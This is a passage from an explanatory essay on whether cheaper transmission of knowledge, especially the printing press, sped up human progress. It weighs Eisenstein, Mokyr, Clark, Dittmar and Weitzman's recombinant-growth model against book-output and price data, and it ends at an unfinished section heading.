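# How Cheaper Transmission of Knowledge Has Affected the Pace of Human Progress

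## What it has cost to pass on knowledge, from writing to computer files

Over some five thousand years people have made knowledge far cheaper to pass on, first by writing it down and later with paper, printing, cheap postage, the telegraph and computer networks. Economists and historians have argued for decades over whether this speeds up progress, and by how much, often using the printing press as a case, and they have not settled the question. Dittmar (2011) reports in *Information Technology and Economic Change* that the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein held that the press opened revolutionary new ways of combining ideas, while the economist Gregory Clark found no evidence of its effect in the productivity of the whole economy. The economic historian Joel Mokyr ranks the press among the most important inventions for giving people access to knowledge, but thinks its effect on the economy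 as a whole was small. Both can be true, because printing was a tiny trade and any larger benefit would have appeared outside it.

### The terms

*Transmission cost* is what it takes, in money, time and loss of content, to get knowledge from one holder to another. If a baker mails a rye bread recipe to a cousin in another town, the transmission cost is a sheet of paper, a stamp, an hour of writing, and whatever the cousin misunderstands, such as how warm "somewhere warm" should be. *Access cost* is Mokyr's term for what it takes to find and use knowledge that already exists. The cousin may own forty cookbooks and not know which rye recipe to trust. Cheap printing lowers transmission cost, but it can raise access cost for a while by adding bad recipes that make the good one harder to find.

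Part of what the baker knows is *codified knowledge*, which someone can set down in words, figures or drawings for a stranger to use, such as the amount of flour, the oven temperature and the baking time. The rest is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people cannot fully put into words and that others learn by practice beside them, such as how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough. If the loaf catches on in the cousin's street, that is *diffusion*, the spread of existing knowledge or techniques to more people and places. If the cousin bakes a loaf that nobody has baked before, that is *innovation*. A cheaper recipe plainly helps diffusion, but it is much harder to show whether it helps innovation.

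Tacit knowledge, the kind people learn by practice, has remained important through every change in the cost of writing. According to UCLA's coursebook on the history of the book, people in medieval Europe learned trades, farming and household skills by doing them, while only a learned few could write. For its first ninety years, printing also spread mostly through printers who knew the technique. According to Dittmar, the method for casting metal type stayed close to a trade secret for nearly a century, and the earliest known published blueprint is in Vannoccio Biringuccio's *Pirotechnia* of 1540.

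### What became cheaper, and when

Writing appeared in Mesopotamia in the late fourth millennium BC. It made knowledge easier to store, since a clay tablet outlasts the person whose knowledge it records, but every copy still took as long to make as the one before. Paper, invented in China about two thousand years ago, lowered the cost of writing surfaces. Paper-mill technology had reached Europe from the Arab world by the 1100s (Dittmar 2019, *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*).

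Woodblock printing, common in East Asia from the Tang dynasty (618–907) and in Europe by the fourteenth century, made copying cheaper. A carver cut a whole page into a block, which a printer could use repeatedly or store for later. But each new page needed a new block. Johannes Gutenberg's movable type, developed in Mainz, Germany, around 1450, removed most of this carving work. Printers in China and Korea had used movable type before him. Gutenberg's hand mould produced metal letters quickly and in quantity, and a printer could reuse the letters from one page to set the next, so the press lowered the cost of the first copy as well as later ones.

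Printing did little to make books cheaper to transport. They were heavy and easily damaged by damp. Dittmar's 2011 paper cites contracts between printers in Lyon and Poitiers in the late 1500s, in which a journey of about 360 kilometres added 20 percent to a book's price. Printers often found it easier to reprint a work locally than to ship it. Letters became cheaper to send in 1840, when Britain's penny post began carrying light ones anywhere in the country for a penny. The telegraph, in commercial use from around the same time, saved time more than money. It delivered in minutes messages that had taken days, but senders paid by length, so they kept messages short and left out content. Computer networks, beginning with the American ARPANET in 1969 and reaching the public through the web in the 1990s, cut the costs of both copying and transmitting information to almost nothing. Search engines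 then cut the cost of finding it, which is access cost in Mokyr's sense.

Trained AI systems are also files that people can copy. An AI system's *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine what its neural network does. *Weight copying* means duplicating those numbers so that a second machine has exactly the same abilities. This passes on even abilities that are hard to put into written instructions, as a baker's feel for dough is.

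### Counting books

The best long-run data on the transmission of knowledge cover books. *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009) estimates the output of manuscripts and printed books in Western Europe from the sixth century to the eighteenth, and finds average growth of around one percent a year. The totals below, for selected centuries, are rounded from the transcription in Vikidia's *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800*.

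| Century | Manuscripts | Printed books |
|---|---|---|
| 6th | 14,000 | none |
| 9th | 202,000 | none |
| 10th | 136,000 | none |
| 12th | 769,000 | none |
| 14th | 2.7 million | none |
| 15th | 5.0 million | 12.6 million |
| 16th | very few | 217 million |
| 17th | very few | 532 million |
| 18th | very few | 984 million |

The same two researchers estimate, according to Our World in Data, that Western Europe produced about 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than its scribes produced in the entire fourteenth century.

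*Historic trends in book production* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, fits one exponential trend to these figures for the manuscript centuries and another for the centuries after 1500. The doubling time of output falls from 104 years in the first period to 43 in the second. (The page's summary mistakenly dates the press to 1492; its own text gives 1439.) This is the closest thing available to a measured change of pace, but it deserves some suspicion.

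The early numbers are weak. To estimate medieval output, Buringh and Van Zanden corrected a sample of manuscripts for over- and under-represented regions and periods. They made so many corrections that AI Impacts calls the results "extremely non-robust". For printed books, they counted titles in library catalogues and multiplied by a rough guess at the print run, rising from about 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500 and 1,000 by 1800. They made no allowance for books of which no copies survive. Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century* therefore repeats their advice to read the figures as low estimates. If the medieval totals are off by different factors in different centuries, the 104 years could change a good deal.

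The 43-year figure is also open to doubt because growth slowed sharply during the print era. Output grew about twelvefold from the fifteenth century to the sixteenth, then 2.4-fold and less than twofold over the next two centuries. At the last of those rates, output would take about 113 years to double, which is no faster than the scribes' average. A single trend line through the print era therefore hides an enormous jump followed by a slow return to something like the old pace. The jump is beyond dispute, but these totals are much weaker evidence of a lasting rise in the growth rate.

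Manuscript output also jumped at times. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals, and finds jumps of 161 years at 900 and 134 at 1200, compared with 180 at 1500 and 138 at 1550, after printing began. AI Impacts warns that it has only one data point per century before 1500, so jumps of that size may not reflect anything people at the time would have noticed. Still, book output could rise sharply without any new way of copying. Nearly 60 percent of the medieval variation in books per head is associated with the number of universities, the number of monasteries, and the share of people living in towns. Demand for books accounted for much of the variation.

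These figures count books rather than knowledge. A thousand more copies of a prayer book raise the total as much as a thousand more copies of an anatomy text, and in the late 1400s almost all the books printed in England were religious. Even by the late 1500s, scientific works made up about 3 percent of printed titles, according to Dittmar's 2019 draft. The table also leaves out anything under 50 pages, including pamphlets, the cheapest thing a press could make. Nor does it show how much each copy was read.

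### Pricing books

Prices are a closer measure of transmission cost, though the most striking example covers only copying. In 1483 the Ripoli Press in Florence charged three florins per quinterno (a gathering of sheets) to set and print 1,025 copies of a translation of Plato's *Dialogues*. A scribe might have charged one florin per quinterno for a single copy, so printing was about 340 times cheaper per copy.

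Book prices at first fell by less than that, dropping by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, according to Dittmar (2011). A possible reason, given in his later draft, is that the labour of writing typically made up about two-thirds of a manuscript's cost. If copying became nearly free and everything else stayed the same, the price would fall by about two-thirds and no further. The match may be a coincidence, but the same limit applies to any technique that makes one step almost free, because the remaining steps then determine the price.

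Prices kept falling, so the other steps must also have become cheaper, or books must have changed. Dittmar's 2019 draft uses more than 1,600 market transactions between 1460 and 1625. About half come from the records of Hernando Colón, Christopher Columbus's son, who noted the price he paid for each book, where he bought it, and the exchange rate. In 1460 a book often cost a year's wages, but by the mid-1500s it cost less than a day's. The price per 200 pages fell from nearly 100 days of an unskilled worker's wages in the 1460s to under one day's by 1600. This slower fall per page suggests that books became cheaper partly because they got shorter. Changes in size, format, binding and subject account for about a third of the decline in price per page.

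These figures are not entirely consistent. Dittmar also estimates that the price per page fell by 2.4 percent a year, which matches a two-thirds drop in fifty years. Over the 140 years to 1600, however, that rate reduces the price only to about one-thirtieth, well short of the hundredfold fall in days of wages. Rising money wages or the small number of very early prices may explain the gap. Clark compares English building craftsmen's wages with the price of a book of standard characteristics and finds a twentyfold gain in the first two hundred years of printing. He had only 32 price quotations for England before 1450, so the trend before the press is uncertain. The English series also has an earlier drop, around 1350, which the economist Timothy Irwin attributes to paper. AI Impacts finds that plausible but is not confident. If Irwin is right, Gutenberg's press may have continued a decline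 in prices that paper had begun.

### What stands in for progress

Answering the question also requires a measure of progress. No one has a direct one, so researchers use proxies, each of which misses some kinds of progress.

*City size* is the usual measure for early modern Europe, where income figures for individual towns scarcely exist. The measure makes sense because more people died in these cities than were born there, so a city grew only if migrants came, and they came for wages, opportunities and a livelier culture. But a capital could grow because a king kept his court there, and city size leaves out whatever happened on farms. It also reflects prosperity from any source, not only from discovery.

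Patents are a convenient measure of invention because each one records a date, a name and a place. They leave out scientific discoveries, which nobody can patent, and inventions whose owners preferred to keep them secret, as the type-casters did. A cut in patent fees can also raise the number of patents without anyone becoming more inventive.

*Wages* should eventually reflect all the effects of cheaper transmission, but they also reflect harvests, plagues and wars. And a small sector can change a great deal without changing average wages. Dittmar points out that economists found no productivity gain from computers either until the mid-1990s. His draft instead examines the salaries of professors at Italian universities. These are a good measure of what employers would pay for learning, but they don't directly measure what the professors discovered.

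*Citations* and *counts of scientists per city* are more awkward measures, because cheaper transmission can raise them by itself. A researcher with access to more papers will cite more of them, even if the work is no better. For scientists and inventions, the draft relies on two German reference works, Poggendorff's biographical dictionary of 1863 and Darmstaedter's handbook of 1908, which lists 1,323 major discoveries and inventions between 1200 and 1650. The compilers worked centuries later from surviving records. Records of discoverers with access to a press were surely more likely to survive, so the press could lengthen the list even if the number of discoveries stayed the same. Dittmar limits the problem by making some comparisons only among cities that had presses.

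### Telling cause from company

Even with a perfect measure, comparing towns that had presses with towns that had none would not isolate the effect of the press on growth. Printers set up shop where they expected customers, and those towns would probably have grown anyway.

Historians cannot assign printing presses to towns at random, so they look for a *natural experiment*, an event that changed conditions for some people or places but not for comparable others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) explains the idea through schooling and pay. People with more schooling earn more, but they may have been more able or driven to begin with. In the United States, children born early in the year start school older, so they have had less schooling when they reach the age at which they can legally leave.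 Month of birth is a matter of chance, so average ability should be the same in every month.

The month of birth then serves as an *instrumental variable*, a factor that shifts the cause under study and affects the outcome only through it. Angrist and Krueger (2001), in *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification*, give the recipe. Call the outcome *Y* (pay), the cause *S* (years of schooling) and the instrument *Z* (time of birth). The estimated effect of *S* on *Y* is

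Cov(*Y*, *Z*) / Cov(*S*, *Z*),

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far two things move together. In plain terms, one takes the difference in pay between men born at different times of year and divides it by the difference in their schooling. Men born in the first quarter had about a tenth of a year less schooling than the rest and earned slightly less, and the ratio comes to a gain in pay of about 10 percent for each extra year. The method throws away most of the variation in schooling and keeps only the part that the calendar caused.

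The estimate depends on the word "only" in that definition. If men born in winter earned less for some reason other than schooling, the estimate would be wrong, and no formula can rule that out. But researchers can look for evidence of such a problem. Angrist and Krueger checked men with college degrees, whom the school-leaving laws had not kept in school, and found no relation between their birth dates and their pay.

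Dittmar (2011) uses a city's distance from Mainz as an instrument for early adoption of printing. Printers who knew the secrets of the trade spread outward from Mainz, so nearer cities tended to get presses sooner. The estimate is valid only if distance from Mainz had no other effect on a city's later growth. It also applies only to cities where distance determined whether they got an early press, a limit on such estimates that Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens worked out in the 1990s. The great university towns would have got an early press at any distance, so Dittmar's later draft drops the instrument in its analysis of science.

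## The view that cheaper transmission speeds up discovery

The French philosopher Condorcet gave an early and very confident statement of this view in *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*. He wrote it in hiding during the French Revolution, and it came out in 1795, the year after he died. He divided history into epochs and began the eighth with the invention of the printing press.

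In that chapter, which Libertarianism.org republishes as *The Print Revolution*, he argued that because a press can make many copies of any work at small expense, facts and discoveries reach more people, and sooner. Each inquirer can then begin with what everyone else has found, including the early steps and half-formed ideas that led to a discovery. As a result, he wrote, "genius appears to have more than doubled its powers." He also thought printing protected people from mistakes, because critics could attack a new error before it spread. And he credited the press with dictionaries, catalogues and tables, which spare readers the work of gathering the same facts again.

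Condorcet gave no measurement for that doubling. He also noted that printing appeared at about the same time as the Turks took Constantinople, after which Greek scholars brought their learning to Italy, and European sailors reached the Americas and found a sea route to Asia. Either event might have stimulated learning without the press.

### What printing changed for scholars

Elizabeth Eisenstein (1968), in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought*, explained in far more detail how extra copies could lead to new ideas. She presented her account as speculation, "possibly unfounded and certainly still shaky", and expanded it into her 1979 book *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*. The book covers six features of print culture, of which dissemination, standardisation and fixity are most relevant to discovery.

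Printing brought each book to more readers, and Eisenstein pointed out that it also brought more books to each reader. Scholars no longer had to travel to compare two authorities and see where they disagreed. Printers published both second-century and twelfth-century maps, for instance, and the confusion encouraged people to sort it out.

Standardisation means that readers far apart have the same text in front of them. Eisenstein's example is the list of errata. A note telling readers to change "eleven" to "seven" on page 40 works only if everyone's page 40 contains the same mistake. Erasmus could publish such a list because his work was printed, whereas every handwritten copy of Saint Jerome's work had its own mistakes. Print also standardised maps, diagrams and tables of figures, which scribes found especially hard to reproduce. Printers could also spread their own mistakes this way, as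 when a Bible of 1631 left "not" out of the commandment against adultery.

Eisenstein used the word *fixity* for the way print preserves a text. Hand copying tended to corrupt texts, and a book that few people wanted could vanish altogether. In 1417 the Italian scholar Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript of Lucretius's poem *De rerum natura*, which describes the ancient theory of atoms. That manuscript has since disappeared. Someone had made a copy, but the poem's survival was uncertain until a printer issued it in 1473, and thirty more editions followed before 1600. Eisenstein argued that scholars who could rely on old work surviving spent less effort on rescuing it and more on going beyond it. They could also tell when something was new, whereas before print nobody could be sure that a "new" technique was not an old one already known elsewhere. She called fixity "a basic prerequisite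 for the rapid advancement of learning".

Fixity has drawn the heaviest criticism. According to the book historian Peter Stallybrass, Adrian Johns holds that printed books were no more fixed or reliable than manuscripts. Eisenstein's own evidence also undercuts Condorcet's claim that error is "resisted from its birth". Renaissance readers believed that a set of mystical writings came from an ancient Egyptian sage, Hermes Trismegistus. Printers issued fifteen editions before 1500 and many more over the next century, before a scholar showed in the early 1600s that the collection dated from the third century AD.

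### Astronomers and their tables

Astronomy is a good test of these mechanisms because astronomers depended on long tables of numbers to work out where a planet would be on a given night. Hand copying was especially damaging to tables, because a reader can often correct a wrong word in a sentence, but a wrong digit looks like any other digit. Eisenstein therefore thought the 1,800 years between the Greek astronomer Hipparchus and Copernicus needed no special explanation, and found it more remarkable that ancient astronomers had made as much progress as they did.

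Copernicus published his argument that the earth goes round the sun in 1543. In 1551 Erasmus Reinhold published the Prutenic Tables, which he had calculated from Copernicus's book, and astronomers used them widely. Anyone who owned both these and the older printed tables could compare two predictions of the same event with what they saw in the sky. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe did this as a teenager in 1563, when Jupiter and Saturn passed close to each other, and found that both sets of tables had the date wrong. He spent decades making better observations, and Johannes Kepler used them to produce new tables in the 1620s. Kepler did the arithmetic with logarithms, a method of turning multiplication into addition that John Napier had recently published in Scotland.

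The historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin thought printing did little to speed up the acceptance of new theories in this period, since Copernicus's book did not get a second edition until 1566. Eisenstein cited Reinhold's tables and Napier's logarithms as evidence against them. Her reply holds for methods of calculation, but astronomers could use Reinhold's numbers without believing that the earth moved, and Tycho himself never accepted that it did. Cheap tables helped him see that there was a problem, but the solution came from years of work at his instruments. We cannot tell from this one case how long astronomers would have taken without the press.

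### Finding what somebody already knows

Stored knowledge is useful only to people who can find what they need, so Joel Mokyr (2007), in *Knowledge, Enlightenment, and the Industrial Revolution*, emphasizes access cost, especially the cost of moving between two kinds of knowledge. *Propositional knowledge* is knowing that something is so, and *The New Knowledge Economy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes it as knowledge of how nature works. *Prescriptive knowledge* is knowing how to do something. A baker who knows that yeast gives off gas as it feeds on sugar has propositional knowledge, and the recipe is prescriptive knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge differs from tacit knowledge because the baker can write down the whole recipe. The skill needed to carry it out, which Mokyr calls competence, is partly tacit.

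Mokyr argues that people who have only the recipe can improve it a little at a time but eventually run out of improvements. Craftsmen mostly reproduced what they had learned and had difficulty borrowing techniques from unrelated trades. Many societies with highly skilled artisans, including those of southern and eastern Asia, went through long periods with little technical change. To keep improving, makers needed a steady supply of new knowledge from outside the workshop, and the people who studied nature needed to hear about makers' problems. Mokyr notes that the Romans knew about glass and optics but never invented eyeglasses, and he suspects this was because the people who had the knowledge had too little contact with the people who felt the need.

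In eighteenth-century Europe these contacts became much easier, through learned societies, encyclopedias, public lectures, letters and travelling craftsmen. *When knowledge was spread around so was prosperity* reports that Mokyr likens Diderot's *Encyclopédie* and the technical handbooks of the time to search engines. These changes would explain why the Industrial Revolution came some three centuries after Gutenberg. Printing had made copies cheap, but the knowledge in them was still hard to find and far from the workshops that could have used it.

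The history of steel supports this view only in part. In 1786 three French scientists, Monge, Berthollet and Vandermonde, published a paper explaining the chemistry of steel, whose properties depend on how much carbon it contains. During the Revolution the French government had them write a 34-page pamphlet on making steel and distributed 15,000 copies. By the 1820s British manuals also explained the chemistry. Mokyr thinks that progress in the industry would have been hard without this knowledge, but acknowledges that many years passed before Henry Bessemer's process made steel cheap in the 1850s. The knowledge was easy to obtain long before then, so lack of access cannot have been the only obstacle.

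Mokyr also concedes that many early inventions in textiles came from dexterity and intuition, and that the study of electricity did little for the economy before the telegraph. Craftsmen had also moved around Europe for centuries, taking their skills with them, without setting off an industrial revolution. He concludes that "something was different after 1750". Lower access costs were one difference, but scientists had also turned towards practical problems, and his account does not separate the two changes.

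### Pairing old ideas

The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, gave the view a mathematical form. He treated each new idea as a combination of old ones, much as a plant breeder gets new varieties by crossing existing ones. The simplest case is to combine ideas two at a time. Each of *n* ideas can go with *n* − 1 others, and since this counts every pair twice, the number of pairs is

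*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

So 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs and 200 ideas give 19,900. Doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of things to try.

Transmission matters because a pair of ideas is useful only if both reach the same person. Suppose two towns have 50 different ideas each and no contact with each other. Each town can make 1,225 pairs, for a total of 2,450. If the towns begin to write to each other, the total rises to 4,950, because people can now also pair an idea from one town with an idea from the other. Contact hasn't produced any inventions yet, but it has given people about twice as many combinations to try.

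Successful pairs then become ideas that people can combine again. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, gives an example in which 1 percent of pairs are useful. From 100 ideas, people find 49 new ones, making 149. These form 6,076 untried pairs, which yield 61 more ideas, making 210. Growth looks ordinary for a few rounds and then becomes extremely fast. The essay compares the curve to two thousand years of income per head, which also stayed low for a long time before rising sharply. This resemblance is weak support for the model, since many other processes also start slowly and then speed up.

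Weitzman did not conclude that progress must explode. His main theme was that the limit lies in people's ability to turn a huge supply of possible ideas into usable ones. If each test in the essay's example cost a million dollars, the whole American economy of 2020 could pay for 21 million tests a year. That is plenty in the fifth round, with 1.6 million untried pairs, and nowhere near enough in the sixth, with 153 million. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the model in one line:

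d*A*/d*t* = *sY* / Φ(*A*).

The left side is the rate at which the stock of useful ideas, *A*, grows. *Y* is the economy's output, *s* is the share of output that goes to research, and Φ(*A*) is the expected cost of one more useful idea. As the stock grows, there are more pairs of ideas to choose from, so this cost falls until it reaches a floor. After that, the pace of discovery depends on how much people spend on research.

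This limits what cheaper transmission can do. If the two towns together can test only 500 pairs a year, they have nearly five years of work without exchanging a letter. Letters would speed up the next discovery only if they helped the towns choose better pairs or test them with less effort. So the model supports the view only where good ideas are scarcer than people to work on them. Europe in 1450 may have been such a place, but the model can't be used to determine whether it was.

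Later economists have proposed different limits on discovery. In a 2021 model by Charles Jones, which *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* also describes, combinations of ideas differ in quality and better ones become extremely rare, so growth stays steady only because the number of combinations keeps growing explosively. Access to more ideas would then always help, as long as people can pick out the promising ones with almost no effort. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018) doubt that they can. In their model, each researcher has access to only part of what humanity knows, and wider access leads to more discovery, but people become worse at sorting through the possibilities as the number of possibilities grows. The Yale economist Songyuan Teng worries instead that recombining old ideas could crowd out fundamentally new ones.

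### A larger audience for something new

Cheap copies also increase what an author or inventor can expect to gain. Someone who spends a year on a treatise and earns the same small sum on each copy makes a hundred times as much from 1,000 buyers as from ten. Condorcet noticed that printers had to look for manuscripts, because a whole people might now read what only a few had read before.

Eisenstein added that printing changed the rules on ownership. In 1469 a Venetian printer obtained the sole right to print and sell a book for a fixed period, and in 1474 Venice became the first state to protect inventors by law. A craftsman who had kept a technique secret could now publish it and still profit. Authors could also hope for lasting fame, since printed copies fixed their names to their work. According to Mokyr, by the eighteenth century people who solved practical problems could expect money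 or, more often, honour. He thinks many of them probably captured little of the value they created.

The market did not always favor new work, however. Cheap copying helps pirates as much as authors, which is why printers wanted exclusive rights. A printer who reissued an ancient classic also had no author to pay. Febvre and Martin observed that for the first centuries of printing, presses reproduced old texts faster than new ones. Eisenstein thought that this could still have led to new theories by giving readers access to more old ideas. Perhaps it did, but because readers combined those ideas, not because authors had a bigger market to write for. The market was often local at first. One firm in Augsburg printed 36,000 books when the town had half that many people, and poor distribution left many early printers with books they could not sell.

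### What would count against it

If cheaper transmission speeds up discovery, new results should increase after the cost falls, and sooner in places where it fell early than in similar places where it fell later. A rise in new results that began before the printing press arrived would count against the view, as would a large rise in copies with no rise in discoveries, inventions or improvements in technique.

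Eisenstein's mechanisms imply that print helped most in subjects that build on stored records, such as astronomy and mapmaking, and least in crafts learned by working with a master. If those crafts advanced just as quickly, something other than print was probably driving progress in both. Mokyr's argument implies that skilled people invent less when cut off from existing knowledge and more when given access to it. If inventors did equally well with and without access, access cost mattered little.

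Weitzman's model implies that new work should more often draw on ideas from places or fields that used to have little contact. It also implies that cheaper transmission will do little to speed up discovery where researchers already have more ideas than they can test, unless the number of researchers or their budgets also grow. The market argument implies that new titles should increase faster than reprints, especially in languages with many readers. Old texts dominated early printing, which counts against this prediction for roughly the first century.

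## The view that cheaper transmission follows progress more than it causes it

Sceptics argue that the printing press was largely a product of progress already under way. Towns grew, universities opened, and merchants needed clerks who could read, so more people wanted books, and craftsmen looked for a cheaper way to supply them. Sceptics agree that the press made books cheap, but they doubt that this did much to speed up discovery or raise earnings.

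### How much books weighed in the economy

In 2001 Gregory Clark called printing's effect on the whole economy "unmeasurably small", a phrase that Dittmar quotes. Clark (2006) explains the arithmetic behind this claim in *A Farewell to Alms*. A country's productivity growth is the sum of the productivity growth in each industry multiplied by that industry's share of national income. If people spend one pound in every thousand on books, then halving the cost of making books saves them fifty pence in a thousand pounds.

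As an illustration, assume that books take 0.1 percent of spending and that their price falls tenfold in a century compared with wages. A tenfold fall over a hundred years works out at about 2.3 percent a year, so the gain to the whole economy is

0.001 × 2.3 percent ≈ 0.002 percent a year.

After the full century, the country is about a quarter of one percent better off, a rate at which incomes would take some 30,000 years to double.

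The 0.1 percent is an assumption, but it is close to Clark's own figures. He estimates that productivity in making books in England rose by 2.6 percent a year from the 1450s to the 1550s. Books took about 0.02 percent of national income in the first decade of the 1500s, when annual output was 20,000 volumes, and 0.11 percent in the 1550s, when it was 100,000. Those two shares don't fit together well, because five times as many books at falling prices should take less than five times the share. But any mistake hardly matters, because even if books had taken ten times the larger share, they would have added only about 0.03 percent a year to national productivity.

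Efficiency in cotton production grew by 2.4 percent a year between the 1760s and the 1860s, slightly more slowly than in book production under the first printers. But cotton made up about 6 percent of national income, and Clark credits it with nearly half of the economy's efficiency gain in those years. Nail-makers became almost seven times as efficient between 1200 and the eve of the Industrial Revolution, but that made little difference to the economy either, because people spent little on nails.

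The timing also favours the sceptics. Clark (2014), in *The Industrial Revolution*, finds that English efficiency growth rose from close to zero to close to 1 percent a year within about fifty years of 1800, some three and a half centuries after Gutenberg. In *The Secret History of the Industrial Revolution*, he describes that change as probably the last in a series of local growth spurts, including one in northern Italy in the fourteenth century, before Europe had the printing press. Even Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, who gives access to knowledge a much larger role than Clark does, accepts that innovation before the Industrial Revolution was too weak to raise the very low growth rates of the time by much.

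### What the sum leaves out

Clark's sum includes only what book buyers saved. It leaves out what economists call *spillovers*, benefits that a product's price does not capture, and these are what historians who think highly of the press have in mind. A cloth merchant who bought a printed arithmetic book might learn to calculate interest and exchange rates and stop losing money on bad bargains. He would gain far more than the price of the book, but the gain would appear in the growth accounts under the cloth trade.

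According to Dittmar, printers issued hundreds of arithmetics for merchants between 1480 and 1550, and the first published description of double-entry bookkeeping appeared in 1494. He thinks print probably did less to spread industrial techniques, which mostly spread when skilled workers moved.

Spillovers are hard to measure because they show up in other people's trades, mixed with everything else that changed there. Account books don't record whether a merchant learned arithmetic from a printed book or from an uncle, and there is no otherwise identical England without a press to compare with the real one. National figures also swing too widely to reveal small effects. Clark puts English efficiency around 1450 at 88 percent of its 1860s level, but his later growth rates imply that by 1600 it was little more than half the 1860s level. That is a fall of more than a third in the first 150 years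 of printing, and nobody attributes it to the press. If spillovers had added 0.05 percent a year, over twenty times the direct effect calculated above, they would have raised efficiency by about 8 percent over the same period, and swings this large would hide that gain completely.

The direct saving can therefore fairly be called "unmeasurably small". National accounts don't measure spillovers, so they can't show whether those were small too. For this reason Dittmar studied cities instead, and found that those with early presses grew much faster.

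Clark weights each industry by spending, which is the right way to find out how much new techniques mattered to the average consumer. But he writes that this could be a very poor guide to how inventive a society was if inventors worked mostly out of curiosity or to impress others. To illustrate this, he works out how someone with modern middle-class tastes, who wants books, glass and spices, would have fared on a wage that rose in line with farm workers' pay. This person would have been nearly two and a half times as well off by the mid-1600s as in the decades around 1300, while actual farm workers were only a third better off. So his spending-weighted calculation is good evidence that printing did not make most people richer for a long time, but much weaker evidence about the pace of discovery.

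### Presses went where the readers were

Universities, monasteries and towns explain much of why some parts of medieval Europe produced more books than others. Demand for books was also rising before the printing press arrived, since scribes made nearly twice as many manuscripts in the fifteenth century as in the fourteenth.

Mainz was a good place to sell books. Duggan, in *Early Music Printing and Ecclesiastic Patronage*, points out that the city was the seat of the largest church province in the Holy Roman Empire, with 17,000 clerics who needed books for services. A church council at Basel ended in 1449 with a call to distribute newly reformed service texts across Europe, at about the time Gutenberg set up his press. In the 1440s Prokop Waldvogel, a goldsmith from Prague, was working on the same problem in Avignon, where he offered to teach a method of "artificial writing" with metal letters.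 Growing demand is a natural explanation when several people look for a cheaper way to copy at about the same time.

The Church remained a major customer. In *Tradition Meets Innovation*, Wegmueller and Sussman (2025) compiled a record of cities, presses and monasteries in the Holy Roman Empire and estimated the chance that a city still without a press would get one in a given period. That chance was more than twice as high in cities with many monasteries as in cities with few. Doucette (2025) argues that the Dominicans, an order of preachers, played a key part in the spread of printing across Europe because presses helped them in their missionary work. Hugh-Jones and Tvede (2023) report in *Technology of cultural transmission I* that the Brethren of the Common Life, a Dutch religious movement whose members earned their living by copying books, moved into printing after 1454.

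This evidence helps explain where presses went, but it doesn't show that they made no difference once they were there. A printer who came to Augsburg to sell prayer books to monks could also print an arithmetic textbook for local merchants. Monasteries are also an imperfect measure of demand. Before 1450 monks copied books as well as reading them, so part of the link between monasteries and medieval book output must come from supply.

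Demand also explains book output in the Middle Ages better than in the century after Gutenberg, when towns and universities grew far too slowly to account for the twelvefold jump. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Buringh and Van Zanden, whose figures the sceptics rely on, attribute much of the jump to falling prices. Cheaper books led people who could already read to buy more of them and gave others more reason to learn. Printers could then work on a larger scale, which cut prices further. So printing itself created part of the demand for books after 1470.

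### What people printed

The effect of cheap copying on useful knowledge should depend on what printers copied, and much of it was religious. In estimates gathered by Hugh-Jones and Tvede, religious works made up 45 percent of Italian books printed before 1501, about 40 percent of English editions between 1480 and 1640, and 35 percent of European editions between 1454 and 1600. These figures count editions, and the religious share of printed paper was probably higher, because religious bestsellers had larger print runs and catalogues miss many cheap pamphlets. A sceptic would take this as strong evidence that people used printing to get more of what they already wanted, and would see no reason to expect more inventions from a growing supply of prayer books.

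Hugh-Jones and Tvede accept the figures but draw a different conclusion. They think printed books changed people's behaviour before passing on much technical knowledge. Many religious books were also manuals of conduct. *The Plain Man's Pathway to Heaven*, a popular English example, had a chapter against idleness that gave four reasons to work hard. Others told servants to work just as hard when nobody was watching, and shopkeepers to price goods honestly. Such conduct mattered to employers, who had few clocks and no telephone, and who took on apprentices for years without knowing whether they would drink, steal or run away. People read the same book many times. One tailor's apprentice found a history of Britain in his master's house and learned most of it by heart in three months.

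Their mathematical model includes traditional production, which needs only labour and capital, and modern production, which also needs technical skill. People can spend time on technical education, which is useful only in modern production, or on learning habits such as diligence and self-control, which make them more productive in both. These habits spread because people gain more from learning them in a more hard-working society, though they fade if people lose interest. When books become cheaper, people first buy the ones that teach habits. Productivity rises slowly over generations until firms find modern production worthwhile. Many people start to want technical books only at that point, and technical knowledge does not grow quickly until then. The slow first stage would explain the long gap between Gutenberg and the Industrial Revolution.

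The argument depends on how the model is set up. Hugh-Jones and Tvede show that for some parameter values this indirect route is the only one that leads to modern growth, and that cheaper technical books alone do nothing. This need not hold for other values, and they do not measure which values fit early modern Europe. The rest of the paper quotes conduct books, catechisms and diaries, which illustrate the theory but don't test it.

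Some of the illustrations also fit the sceptics' simpler account, in which people bought religious books because they were religious. Hugh-Jones and Tvede note that women learned to read in growing numbers although few did skilled paid work, and infer that reading must have been useful for something besides job skills. By the eighteenth century, women in Sweden were as likely as men to be able to read. But a woman who wanted to read the Bible for its own sake would also have learned. Hugh-Jones and Tvede also admit that many of the books condemned greed and others were purely religious, such as guides to dying well.

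Their theory supports the optimists in an odd way, because it holds that printing had a large effect on growth through manners and morals. They think books did little to pass on craft skill in this period, since most of it was tacit. Condorcet's belief that each inquirer would start from everyone else's discoveries plays little part in their account until the late nineteenth century.

### Who vouched for a printed book

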